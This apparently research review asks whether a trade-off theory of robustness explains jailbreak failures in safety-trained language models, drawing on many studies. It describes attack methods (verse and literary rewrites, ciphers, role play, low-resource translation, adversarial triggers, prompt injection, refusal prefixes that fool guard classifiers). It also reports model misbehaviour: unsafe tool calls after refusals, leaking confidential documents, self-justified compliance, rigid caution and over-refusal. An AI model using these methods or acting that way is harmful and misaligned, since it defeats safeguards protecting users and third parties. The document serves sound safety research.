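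Attack transfer is also hard to interpret. Developers pretrain on similar text and worry about similar misuse, so an attack that works on many models would be consistent with HOT if training had given them all little protection against the same rare hazard. A clear test would require models that developers had deliberately hardened against different hazards.

The SOC predictions have the weakest basis. A sandpile stays near its critical point because each added grain can change it, but a deployed network's parameters stay the same from one request to the next. If anything drives the network to a critical point, it probably does so during training, and the theory does not specify a mechanism.

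### The same inputs before and after hardening

Suppose a hardened model gives harmful answers to 2% of familiar harmful requests and 40% of unfamiliar ones. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* explains such results without any trade-off. In its account, the model learned something during safety training that produces refusals on inputs like the training data, but not the rule its developers intended. HOT attributes the difference to developers concentrating the model's protection on familiar requests. Because both accounts explain the difference, it doesn't favour either one, and neither would a larger difference.

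To interpret the 40% failure rate on unfamiliar requests after hardening, we also need the rate on the same requests before hardening. If it was 25%, hardening made the model more likely to fail on them, as HOT predicts. If it was also 40%, hardening had no effect on them, and the failures show an ordinary generalization gap. If it was 60%, some of the protection carried over, and the remaining failures are on requests the model has not yet learned to handle.

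The earlier version must already refuse a good share of these requests, or the test cannot detect a meaningful drop in refusals. The researchers must use the same judge and the same number of attempts for both versions, and they must keep the unfamiliar requests, and anything closely resembling them, out of the hardening data. Comparing different companies' models is no substitute. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) associates greater investment in alignment with more consistent answers to reworded ethical questions, but the models it compares differ in many other ways. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it compares three strengths of training and finds the heaviest the least robust, but it concerns ecological decisions.

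Even a clear rise from 25% to 40% would not establish HOT. Further training of any kind can degrade a network, so researchers would need a control model given the same amount of extra training on unrelated material. Networks also tend to forget what they learned earlier when they train only on new material. Zhou and colleagues' hares lost their barrier in a similar way, after many generations without a spark there. If mixing the old safety examples back in restores the old performance without reducing the new performance, the model had enough capacity for both, so a shortage of capacity was not the cause.

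An unchanged failure rate would be ambiguous for a different reason. A defender of HOT could say that the developers had resources to spare, since a larger budget can reduce the damage from every hazard. If that reply is always available, no experiment can count against the theory. HOT is testable only if researchers name the scarce resource in advance and vary it. For example, they could harden one copy of a model while holding its over-refusal rate constant, and harden another while letting that rate rise. If tolerance for over-refusal is the scarce resource, the first copy should get worse on unfamiliar requests, and the second should get worse by less or not at all.

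### Attackers who choose their requests

In the forest model, sparks fall with fixed probabilities however the forester arranges the trees. People who want a language model to misbehave, however, look for requests that work. As soon as one of them finds a rare kind of request that succeeds and posts it online, that kind of request stops being rare.

In the earlier example of three hazards, the tuned design had an expected loss of 1.82, compared with 3 for the equal split. An attacker who knows the defences will choose the rare hazard every time, and the tuned design then loses 13.49 on each attack. The equal split still loses 3, whichever hazard the attacker picks. No other division of the same budget has a worst loss as low as 3, so the equal split is the best design against this attacker.

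Most people who send harmful requests are not so skilled, and the right design depends on the share who are. If skilled attackers send 1% of harmful requests and the rest follow the usual frequencies, the tuned design has an expected loss of 1.94, well below 3. The two designs have equal expected losses when skilled attackers send about 10%. The blog post *Is 99% Enough?* (2025) advises safety researchers to put attacks out of reach of 99% of users and not to worry too much about attacks that need heavy optimization. That advice fits the 1% case, and it is sensible if the remaining 1% of users do about as much harm per request as everyone else. It is much less sensible for help with a biological weapon, where one capable and determined person could account for nearly all of the expected harm.

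A developer who expects skilled attackers to send 10% of harmful requests does best by giving about 59% of the resource to the common hazard and about 20% to each of the others. The worst loss then falls from 13.49 to 4.92, and the expected loss is 2.30, compared with roughly 3 for both the tuned design and the equal split. Companies that use automated attackers to search for weak spots, as OpenAI does, are in effect preparing for this kind of opponent. The more weight they give to what those attackers find, the less their models should resemble a HOT forest. Newman and colleagues made a similar argument about risk-averse foresters, though those foresters are cautious because they dislike large losses, while developers are cautious here because they face an opponent.

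*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that HOT extends to disruptions whose distribution changes over time, and cites work by Zhou and colleagues as an adaptive version. But in their simulation, the sparks were not aimed at the forests' weak points. Alderson and Doyle describe something closer to the contest between attackers and developers, a spiral in which engineers respond to each fragility by adding complexity, which creates new fragilities. The history of jailbreaks and patches looks like such a spiral, but it would look much the same if models had many weaknesses from the start and developers were fixing them one at a time.

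### Protection that carries over

Neural networks are useful because what they learn from some examples applies to others. A model that learns to refuse instructions for making one poison may also refuse instructions for a second poison that did not appear in its training. The probability-loss-resource model excludes this kind of generalization. Manning and colleagues write that the "only interaction between events" is the limit on total resources, so resources the designer uses against one hazard give no protection against another.

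Suppose the example includes some carry-over, so that each unit of protection against one hazard also counts as half a unit against each of the other two. Under the tuned division of 70.3%, 22.2% and 7.4%, the losses become 1.17 for the common hazard, 1.64 for the uncommon one and 1.86 for the rare one. An equal split would give 1.50 for each. The rare hazard's loss is still larger under the tuned design than under an equal split, but only by about a quarter. Without carry-over, it was four and a half times as large. A developer interested only in the average loss would put all the protection into the common hazard. The other two would then cause a loss of 2 each, which is less than the 3 they each caused under an equal split with no carry-over.

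Heavy concentration on familiar attacks is therefore not by itself a sign of HOT fragility. If the developer adds resources for the common hazard without taking any from the others, some of the added protection carries over and makes the rare hazard less damaging. If the developer moves resources from the rare hazard to the common one, the rare hazard becomes more damaging, but by less than HOT predicts. Whether hardening helps or harms a model on unfamiliar inputs depends on how much protection carries over and how limited the resources are, and neither is known in advance for a real model.

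A supporter of HOT could reasonably reply that if protection carries over, it probably does so because many kinds of harmful request pass through the same mechanism in the network. Alderson and Doyle regard automated control systems as the main source of "robust yet fragile" behavior in complex systems, because the controls that provide robustness in normal conditions can produce extreme fragility "if they fail or are hijacked". A shared refusal mechanism could protect a model against wordings that nobody anticipated and still give an attacker a single target. If that mechanism failed, the model would be exposed to every kind of harmful request at once. A model could therefore pass the before-and-after test on unfamiliar requests and remain very fragile to interference with the mechanism.

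## How refusal holds up on inputs unlike the training data

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the usual explanation for these failures, which it called mismatched generalization. A model learns from its pretraining text to read many languages, formats and codes, but developers supply examples of refusal in only some of them. If a harmful request arrives in a form that the model understands but safety training didn't cover, the model answers it like any other request.

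One study tested models on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude v1.3 gave none. When the same requests were encoded, GPT-4 complied with 11 and Claude with 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with only one, because it could seldom make sense of the encoding. The weakness therefore appeared as models became more capable.

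Mismatched generalization is a kind of generalization gap. Wei and colleagues described a second way safety training can fail, which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set those two aims against each other. This trade-off is between safety and usefulness, whereas HOT concerns trade-offs between hazards.

One of Wei and colleagues' results looks more like HOT. Claude v1.3 refused nearly all the role-play attacks, including one that got harmful answers from GPT-4 on three quarters of the requests. Evidence suggests Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it refused even a harmless request in that form. Yet for each of the 32 requests, some other attack in the test succeeded. Without an earlier version of Claude for comparison, we can't tell whether the role-play training made those other attacks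 easier. The researchers acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were proprietary.

### Harmful requests in literary form

Newer models still have the weakness. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into verse and tried them on 25 models. The average attack success rate was 62% for hand-written poems and about 43% for automatic conversions. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 47% of 1,200 poems and 10% of 1,197 prose prompts.

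Some of the same researchers then built a larger test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), with five other literary and scholarly styles. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate, a public benchmark for AI safety, in these styles. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and between 36.8% and 64.7% for the rewritten ones, depending on the style. The gap appeared across the categories of harm. The same three judge models voted on every answer.

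Galisai and colleagues suspect that many models' refusals depend on the wording of a dangerous request rather than on what the user wants. That may be right, but besides changing the style, their rewritten prompts each give the model an interpretation task whose answer contains the harmful content. Galisai and colleagues say they deliberately exploit competing objectives as well as mismatched generalization. The added task may explain some of the roughly 50-point gap.

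The gap also varies widely between developers. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the rewritten requests, 14 points more than for the originals. OpenAI's models were at about 42%, several developers' models were above 65%, and Moonshot AI's had the widest gap, at 72.5 points. Anthropic's models had a low failure rate on the originals and the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, which would not be expected if getting better at refusing familiar requests always made models worse at refusing unfamiliar ones. Companies have different budgets and methods, so this does not refute HOT, but models can evidently refuse direct requests without having a large gap.

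Small changes in wording can affect whether a model refuses, even when the request is not disguised. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) describes an experiment with 116 requests and eight models. When the researchers changed requests for help with misconduct into questions about whether the misconduct was acceptable, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%. In a separate check, the models identified at least 94% of the edited requests as misconduct. But the edit changed more than the wording, because it asked for a judgment instead of help, and "no" is an easy answer to that kind of question.

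### Other languages

Translating a request changes its form but not the task. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) translated 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests to test three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text on the web, 78.9% in seven languages with less, and 43.9% in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. In those six languages, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average.

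The decline was much steeper for some models than for others. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in the first group to 28.8% in the last, while Gemma-2-9B's fell from 94.5% to 70.3%. Here too, the model that refused most often on familiar inputs, Gemma, also refused most often on unfamiliar ones.

Aziz and colleagues also found that an internal signal separating harmful from harmless requests in the high-resource languages still separated them in the others, but more weakly, and often too weakly to produce a refusal. Safety training had therefore partly carried over, even where the models' answers did not show it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from training experiments: safety data in high-resource languages alone contains useful knowledge, but that knowledge does not reliably transfer to other languages without some examples in those languages.

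A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers, because it cannot help with a request it misunderstands. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models' understanding by asking them to summarize the aim of each request. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the aim of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, although genuine refusals also made up a smaller share of their harmless answers. Larger models understood more, and refusal was the most common kind of harmless answer in every language for both them and closed commercial models.

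*TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, counts off-target answers separately. Harmful and off-target answers combined were more common in languages with fewer resources. The models also refused harmless prompts, often near 50% of them, at similar rates in English and the African languages.

Refusal can be stronger or weaker outside English, depending on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gives refusal rates for harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English and between 74.9% and 93.0% in the Indian languages. Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English and between 63.8% and 76.4% in the Indian languages.

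Those figures come from prompts that suggested real deployment. When the prompt instead included an explicit statement that it was part of an evaluation, refusal rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. For Qwen3-32B in Kannada it rose from 63.8% to 88.9%, close to the model's 91.5% in English under the same condition. The model was therefore able to refuse in Kannada but often did not. More generally, safety tests whose prompts look like tests may overstate how often models would refuse the same requests in ordinary use.

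### From answers to actions

Developers increasingly build agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as sending messages or moving money. Most refusal training still concerns text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training also governs actions.

The researchers wrote matched versions of each request, one for ordinary chat and others for a setting with tools, such as placing trades or retrieving patient records. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions. In chat, the five models refused between 44% and 76% of harmful requests. Of the requests each model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call was 9.8% for Command R 7B, 13.2% for Gemma-3-27B, 22.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.7% for Mistral-7B and 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because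 the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Models were still less likely to make an unsafe call on a request they had refused in chat. Gupta and colleagues' figures imply that Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, twice the rate for those it had refused. For Qwen, the two rates were about 62% and 52%. Part of this difference may arise because the requests a model refuses in chat are more blatant. The models had learned something that applied to tools, but they needed prompting to use it. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%.

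Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that six models sometimes refused a request in text but carried out the forbidden action through a tool in the same response. They counted 219 such cases even with safety reminders in the system prompt.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) suggests that a model can handle harmful requests well and still misbehave in other ways. The paper studies models trained to have a particular character and then trained further with reinforcement learning on written rules. These models answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. But a judge found subtle misalignment in 15.0% to 40.5% of their answers to other questions, compared with 1.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Two of the trained models also forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a test where gpt-oss-20b declined. The judge flagged some answers only because they were politically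 sensitive, so the higher percentages probably overstate the problem.

### Caution in the wrong place

A safety-trained model can also fail by being cautious when caution does harm. Suppose an agent notices a program writing a lot of data to a company's file server. The safe choice is normally to leave the program alone and wait for a person to check. If the agent then learns that the program is ransomware encrypting the files, waiting becomes harmful.

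Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas, each in an original version and in one with an update that reversed which action was best. Models that chose correctly at first kept the same action after the update 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on ordinary commonsense questions altered in the same way. All 12 models did this more often on the safety dilemmas, with differences ranging from 0.8 percentage points for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

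Models were most rigid after the update on the group of dilemmas where they had scored best before it, with 93.8% correct. HOT would predict this, but there were only three groups, which is too few to establish a pattern. Across individual models, accuracy before the update did not predict rigidity.

Choi and Kwon examined 121 written explanations of wrong choices from 11 models. Ten of the models acknowledged the update in every explanation, so most models' errors did not come from misunderstanding it. About three quarters of all the explanations ruled out the better action whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead treated the update as false or manipulative in 67% of its 21 explanations, which it never did on the commonsense questions.

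Such suspicion is useful because people who want to misuse a model do give it false information. Choi and Kwon warn that a model which accepts updates more readily may also be easier to manipulate, and they leave open whether developers can improve both its response to true updates and its resistance to manipulation. If they cannot, protection against false updates causes errors when the updates are true, which is a robustness trade-off. Among these results, this is the most promising place to look for HOT. But Choi and Kwon did not test the models before safety training, and safety dilemmas may be harder than commonsense questions for reasons unrelated to training.

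*Syntactic Framing Fragility* measures consistency rather than rigidity. Elkins and Chun gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas in four wordings, such as "they should" and "they should not" do something, and asked whether the model agreed. They counted rejecting "they should not" as endorsing the action, then compared how often each model endorsed the same action under each wording. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates is 0 if it is fully consistent and 1 if it completely reverses itself. The gap averaged 0.81 for small open-source models and 0.36 for commercial models, both American and Chinese.

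If the difference comes from greater investment in alignment, as Elkins and Chun believe, it is evidence against HOT, because under HOT the more heavily trained models should be more fragile to odd wordings. But commercial models vary widely, from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The open-source models may also have scored as highly inconsistent because they tend to disagree with any proposal about a difficult dilemma. This explanation is simpler than Elkins and Chun's, which is that the models overlook the word "not". The models disagreed more often than they agreed under all four wordings, and 97% of the time under one of them. A model with this tendency would score as highly inconsistent even if it read each sentence correctly, and its problem would be closer to over-refusal than to a failure of grammar.

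### When a refusal phrase passes for safety

The clearest example of a model learning the wrong cue comes from safety classifiers, the separate models companies use to screen prompts and answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data used to train some of these classifiers. One widely used training set labels all 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts as harmless. A classifier could do well on that data by treating any refusal phrase as a sign of safety.

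Feng and colleagues tested how classifiers respond when a polite refusal is added to the start of a harmful answer and the rest is left unchanged. WildGuard-7B correctly marked 67% of the original answers as harmful. Adding one of three refusal phrases changed its verdict to harmless on 37.7% of all the answers, while adding neutral sentences changed it on only 0.7%. Two classifiers whose training data included more varied safe answers, such as explanations of risk and offers of other help, changed their verdicts on about 5%, and neutral sentences had nearly the same effect on them.

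This failure resembles a HOT forest in that the classifier works well on data like its training set and fails badly after a small, specific change. But HOT also implies that removing the fragility should make performance worse in some other way. Feng and colleagues suppressed a small number of internal components in seven classifiers, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%. The classifiers remained about as good at detecting harmful answers and recognizing real refusals. Since the flaw could be reduced this much with so little loss, it seems to come from unvaried training data rather than from a tradeoff over a scarce resource.

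This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because the classifier is separate from the language model it protects. But it does affect how researchers measure refusal, since a study that used such a classifier as its judge would miss some harmful answers that begin with a refusal.

### Training that does carry over

If models fail on new inputs because they have learned surface cues, training them to reason about why a request is harmful might help. OpenAI applied this idea to its o-series models using written specifications, a method it announced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024).

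Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared several kinds of safety training by fine-tuning copies of two open 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests. One copy of each model learned to refuse outright, one to reason from detailed rules, and one to reason from a short principle and example cases. The researchers then tested all the copies on plain harmful requests and on two kinds of jailbreak that the training did not target. In one kind, another model rewrites the request, and the other kind uses persuasion. The table gives the attack success rates.

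| Model | Added training | Plain requests | Rewriting | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Outright refusal | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Detailed rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Example cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Deepthought-8B | Outright refusal | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
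| Deepthought-8B | Detailed rules | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Deepthought-8B | Example cases | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Every kind of training lowered the success of both jailbreaks on both models. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that a test of HOT requires, because LLaMA-3-8B already refused nearly all plain requests and many of the jailbreaks. Further training could have made it more vulnerable, but made it less so. Training on reasoning was not clearly better than training on outright refusal, which worked best in three of the four comparisons. Training on example cases worked best in the other.

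A defender of HOT could point to the training's side effects. The copies that learned outright refusal also refused many more harmless requests, and the reasoning copies became somewhat less helpful. If the limited resource is tolerance for over-refusal, Jin and colleagues let it grow instead of holding it fixed. Their experiment counts against the claim that more safety training necessarily creates weaknesses elsewhere, but it does not show what would happen to a model with a fixed limit on over-refusal.

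Jin and colleagues did get a HOT-like result when they put the rules in the prompt instead of training the models on them. With a detailed list of rules to reason about, LLaMA-3-70B's failure rate on plain requests fell from 1.3% to 0.6%, but the success rate of the rewriting attack rose from 33.6% to 58.5% and that of the persuasion attack from 39.3% to 51.1%. They suggest that the list drew the model's attention to the hazards it named and away from others, which would be the kind of trade-off HOT predicts.

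Three results make that explanation doubtful. The fall on plain requests was about two requests out of 313. A short prompt with example cases but no long list also raised the success rate of the rewriting attack, to 55.2%. And Deepthought-8B, which had prior training in reasoning, became more resistant to both attacks with either prompt, so the problem may be asking a model to deliberate when it has not learned how.

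Training models to reason does not guarantee robust refusal either. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained to reason about harmless mathematics or coding problems can generate justifications for complying with harmful requests, and then comply. In the study by Elkins and Chun, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was about half as sensitive to wording as the ordinary version, but reasoning helped other model families less and made results worse on some dilemmas.

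OpenAI's alignment team makes the broadest claim that training carries over to new inputs. The team used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic conversations. It reports that the models improved on alignment tests unlike their training data and became harder to steer towards harm with adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning. These traits cover more than refusal, so the result does not contradict the failures on poems or in Swahili, but it does show that optimizing a model's behavior on one set of inputs can improve its behavior on others.

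### What was there before training

A model with attack success rates of 4% on direct requests and about 55% on rewritten ones is unevenly protected, and testing it only with direct requests would badly overstate its safety. Developers can act on that without knowing the cause. The two rates don't show whether training weakened the model on rewritten requests, which would require comparing its answers with those of an earlier version of the same model.

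Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, offer some evidence about where unsafe answers come from. They taught six small models to reason about safety, using examples from seven stronger ones. After training, the models' unsafe answers resembled their original behavior more closely than their safe answers did. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each request and kept the one least like the original model, attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on three sets of tests.

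This fits a generalization gap, in which old behavior survives where training did not replace it. The original models were chat models that already refused some requests, so an answer that training had made less safe should have looked unlike their answers. But the comparison uses averages, which could easily hide a few requests that the original model refused and the trained model answered. Finding them would require comparing the two versions request by request. Safety training may also change the wording of refusals so much that any other answer looks like the original model's by contrast.

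## Whether attacks transfer between models

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and also works on another. Transfer offers a clue to where a model's weak points come from. If HOT is right, the weak points lie where the model's developers put little protection, so attacks should transfer well between models with similar safety training and poorly between models with different safety training. If the weak points come from pretraining, or from a way of representing language that many networks share, attacks should transfer regardless of safety training.

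Transfer alone can't rule out highly optimized tolerance, because companies that worry about similar misuse may all leave their models with little protection against the same rare request. The most informative experiments therefore change one part of training and keep the others fixed.

### Models that represent text in similar ways

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Applying each jailbreak to 313 harmful requests produced 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the original request. The average score was the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the jailbreak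 counted as a success if any answer scored at least 0.5.

To measure how alike two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their internal activity about four fifths of the way through each network. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. If G₁ is the set of all these neighbouring pairs in one model and G₂ is the set in the other, the similarity is

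|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or one third. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure reflects how the models represent ordinary text and should depend little on how they refuse.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was always good when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes good when they were less similar. The relationship between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

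Models from one family tend to share pretraining data and safety training, so this correlation fits either explanation. The researchers therefore ran three experiments in which they increased the similarity directly, by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family. They used the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in some of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, yet the student's representations of text became more like the teacher's, and jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. This held both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new attacks developed against the students.

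HOT does not predict that result, because the students learned nothing directly about the teachers' safety training. Shared representations explain it better. Angell and colleagues go further and conclude that jailbreaks reflect a fundamental flaw in how models represent context, not just a failure of safety training to generalize. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If two models represent an odd prompt in the same way and neither learned to refuse prompts of that kind, both will comply, which would be a shared failure to generalize.

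A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks in which the model plays a persona transferred far more often than those written in cipher. It suggests that ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. Another, simpler reason is that an encoded request can't work on a model that can't read the code, as Wei and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrate.

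*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) supports the idea that attacks transfer through what models have in common. It compares attacks on a model's input, which any model can receive, with attacks that interfere directly with one model's internal activity. The internal attacks jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed on others. Among models that process both images and text, input attacks transferred, and internal attacks transferred only if the models' representations were similar enough.

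### Strings that work on one model and fail on the next

Some attacks use an adversarial trigger, a string of tokens found by automatic search that often looks like nonsense. Early research reported that triggers developed on one model worked on many others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models. Six of them, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had received preference training for safety, and the other seven had not. The researchers measured how much each trigger raised the attack success rate on 25 harmful requests.

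Triggers from the source-model combinations that worked best in the earlier research had an average effect close to zero on all six preference-trained models. They worked on some of the other models, such as Koala-7B, but not consistently. Two other search methods gave similar results.

Triggers did not even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, although the same company trained both. Either HOT or shared pretraining would give reason to expect some transfer between them. But triggers developed on the larger model raised that model's attack success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, so they had little effect that could transfer.

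Meade and colleagues then examined models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone. Several were about as safe as the preference-trained models on harmful requests without triggers. One of them, trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, gave fewer harmful answers on average than one of the Starling models. But after 100 steps of the search, triggers had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the study's main fine-tuned models, while they had not raised it at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Triggers from other models also transferred to several of the fine-tuned models, but hardly at all to those two.

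A trigger that worked on a fine-tuned model usually worked for other kinds of harmful request too. The researchers developed triggers on 25 requests and tested them on five other sets, which included hate speech and controversial topics. On the four models they discuss in most detail, the triggers were more effective on 25 new requests from the original benchmark than on the requests used to develop them. They were about as effective on three of the other sets and weaker on the last, though still useful to an attacker. All the requests were similar in length and many were similar in style, which may have helped. Even so, the triggers seem to have defeated refusal in general, as one would expect if refusing many kinds of harmful request depends on the same mechanism.

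Llama 2 and Gemma were less vulnerable to nonsense strings than the lightly trained models. If heavy safety training made models weaker on unexpected inputs, they should have been more vulnerable, because a nonsense string is very unlike the requests developers usually expect. The models differed in many other ways, though, so preference training may not be the reason. When Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by both methods, the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference training to work properly.

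More recent attacks transfer better, but their success does not closely follow model family. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B had an average success rate of 35.5% on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, while averages on four Llama models ranged from 24.0% to 50.2%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the hardest to break. On every target, the prompts most aggressively optimized against Qwen2.5-14B did worse than a second group, possibly because they exploited that model's peculiarities. The paper explicitly avoids attributing the transfer to family similarity or shared weaknesses in refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines whether measurable properties of the attacks and prompts, including their effect on internal refusal features, explain transfer.

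### Models with identical training

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came closer to a controlled test. For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, they took three separately pretrained models with 1 billion parameters. The three differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting values and the order of its data. They then gave two copies of each of the 75 models the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

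The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They recorded how often each prompt got past each model's refusals and correlated these rates between pairs of models. They also checked how many of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten did the same to the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
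|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Once the run had changed, also changing the pretraining data made little further difference. Even repeating a run from its original seed produced models with a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in how processors calculate can change the course of training. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

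Pretraining data affected how often a model failed more than which jailbreaks it failed on. It accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the individual run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%.

HOT implies that models with identical training should have weak points in similar places. Although the correlation of 0.811 is consistent with this, part of it is agreement that any two models would show, because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request on one group of prompts, the difference in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the difference between models' weak points therefore seems to come from chance in pretraining, which neither the developers' expectations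 nor the text they chose can explain.

A defender of HOT could answer that two foresters with the same fire records might cut their firebreaks in slightly different places. The large, thinly protected plots would be in the same part of both forests, and only the exact points where fire gets through would differ. The experiment does not exclude this, because all 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples. The researchers repeated the safety training with other public data on three of the base models, and the gap between same-run and different-run pairs hardly changed (0.178, compared with 0.175), so the gap is not specific to one safety dataset. But testing whether safety data determine which jailbreaks work would require comparing copies of a single base model that had learned to refuse from different data.

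The close agreement within a run counts against self-organized criticality. A network near a critical point should be sensitive to small disturbances, but shuffling the safety examples barely changed which jailbreaks succeeded. The sensitivity appeared during pretraining instead.

These models are very small by current standards, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. Based on its labels, the average failure rate was 53%, but this fell to about 28% when the researchers corrected for its errors. Human labels for four of the models still showed more agreement within a run than between runs.

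### Attacks from public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition to attack commercial models that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents, to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. Many were prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user may have asked for nothing harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

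When the organizers tried successful attacks on other models, attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. One template, with small changes, broke three Gemini models on 45% to 58% of the behaviors tested, and broke Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B on 33% each. The organizers warned of correlated failures, in which one attack defeats many systems at once.

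*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

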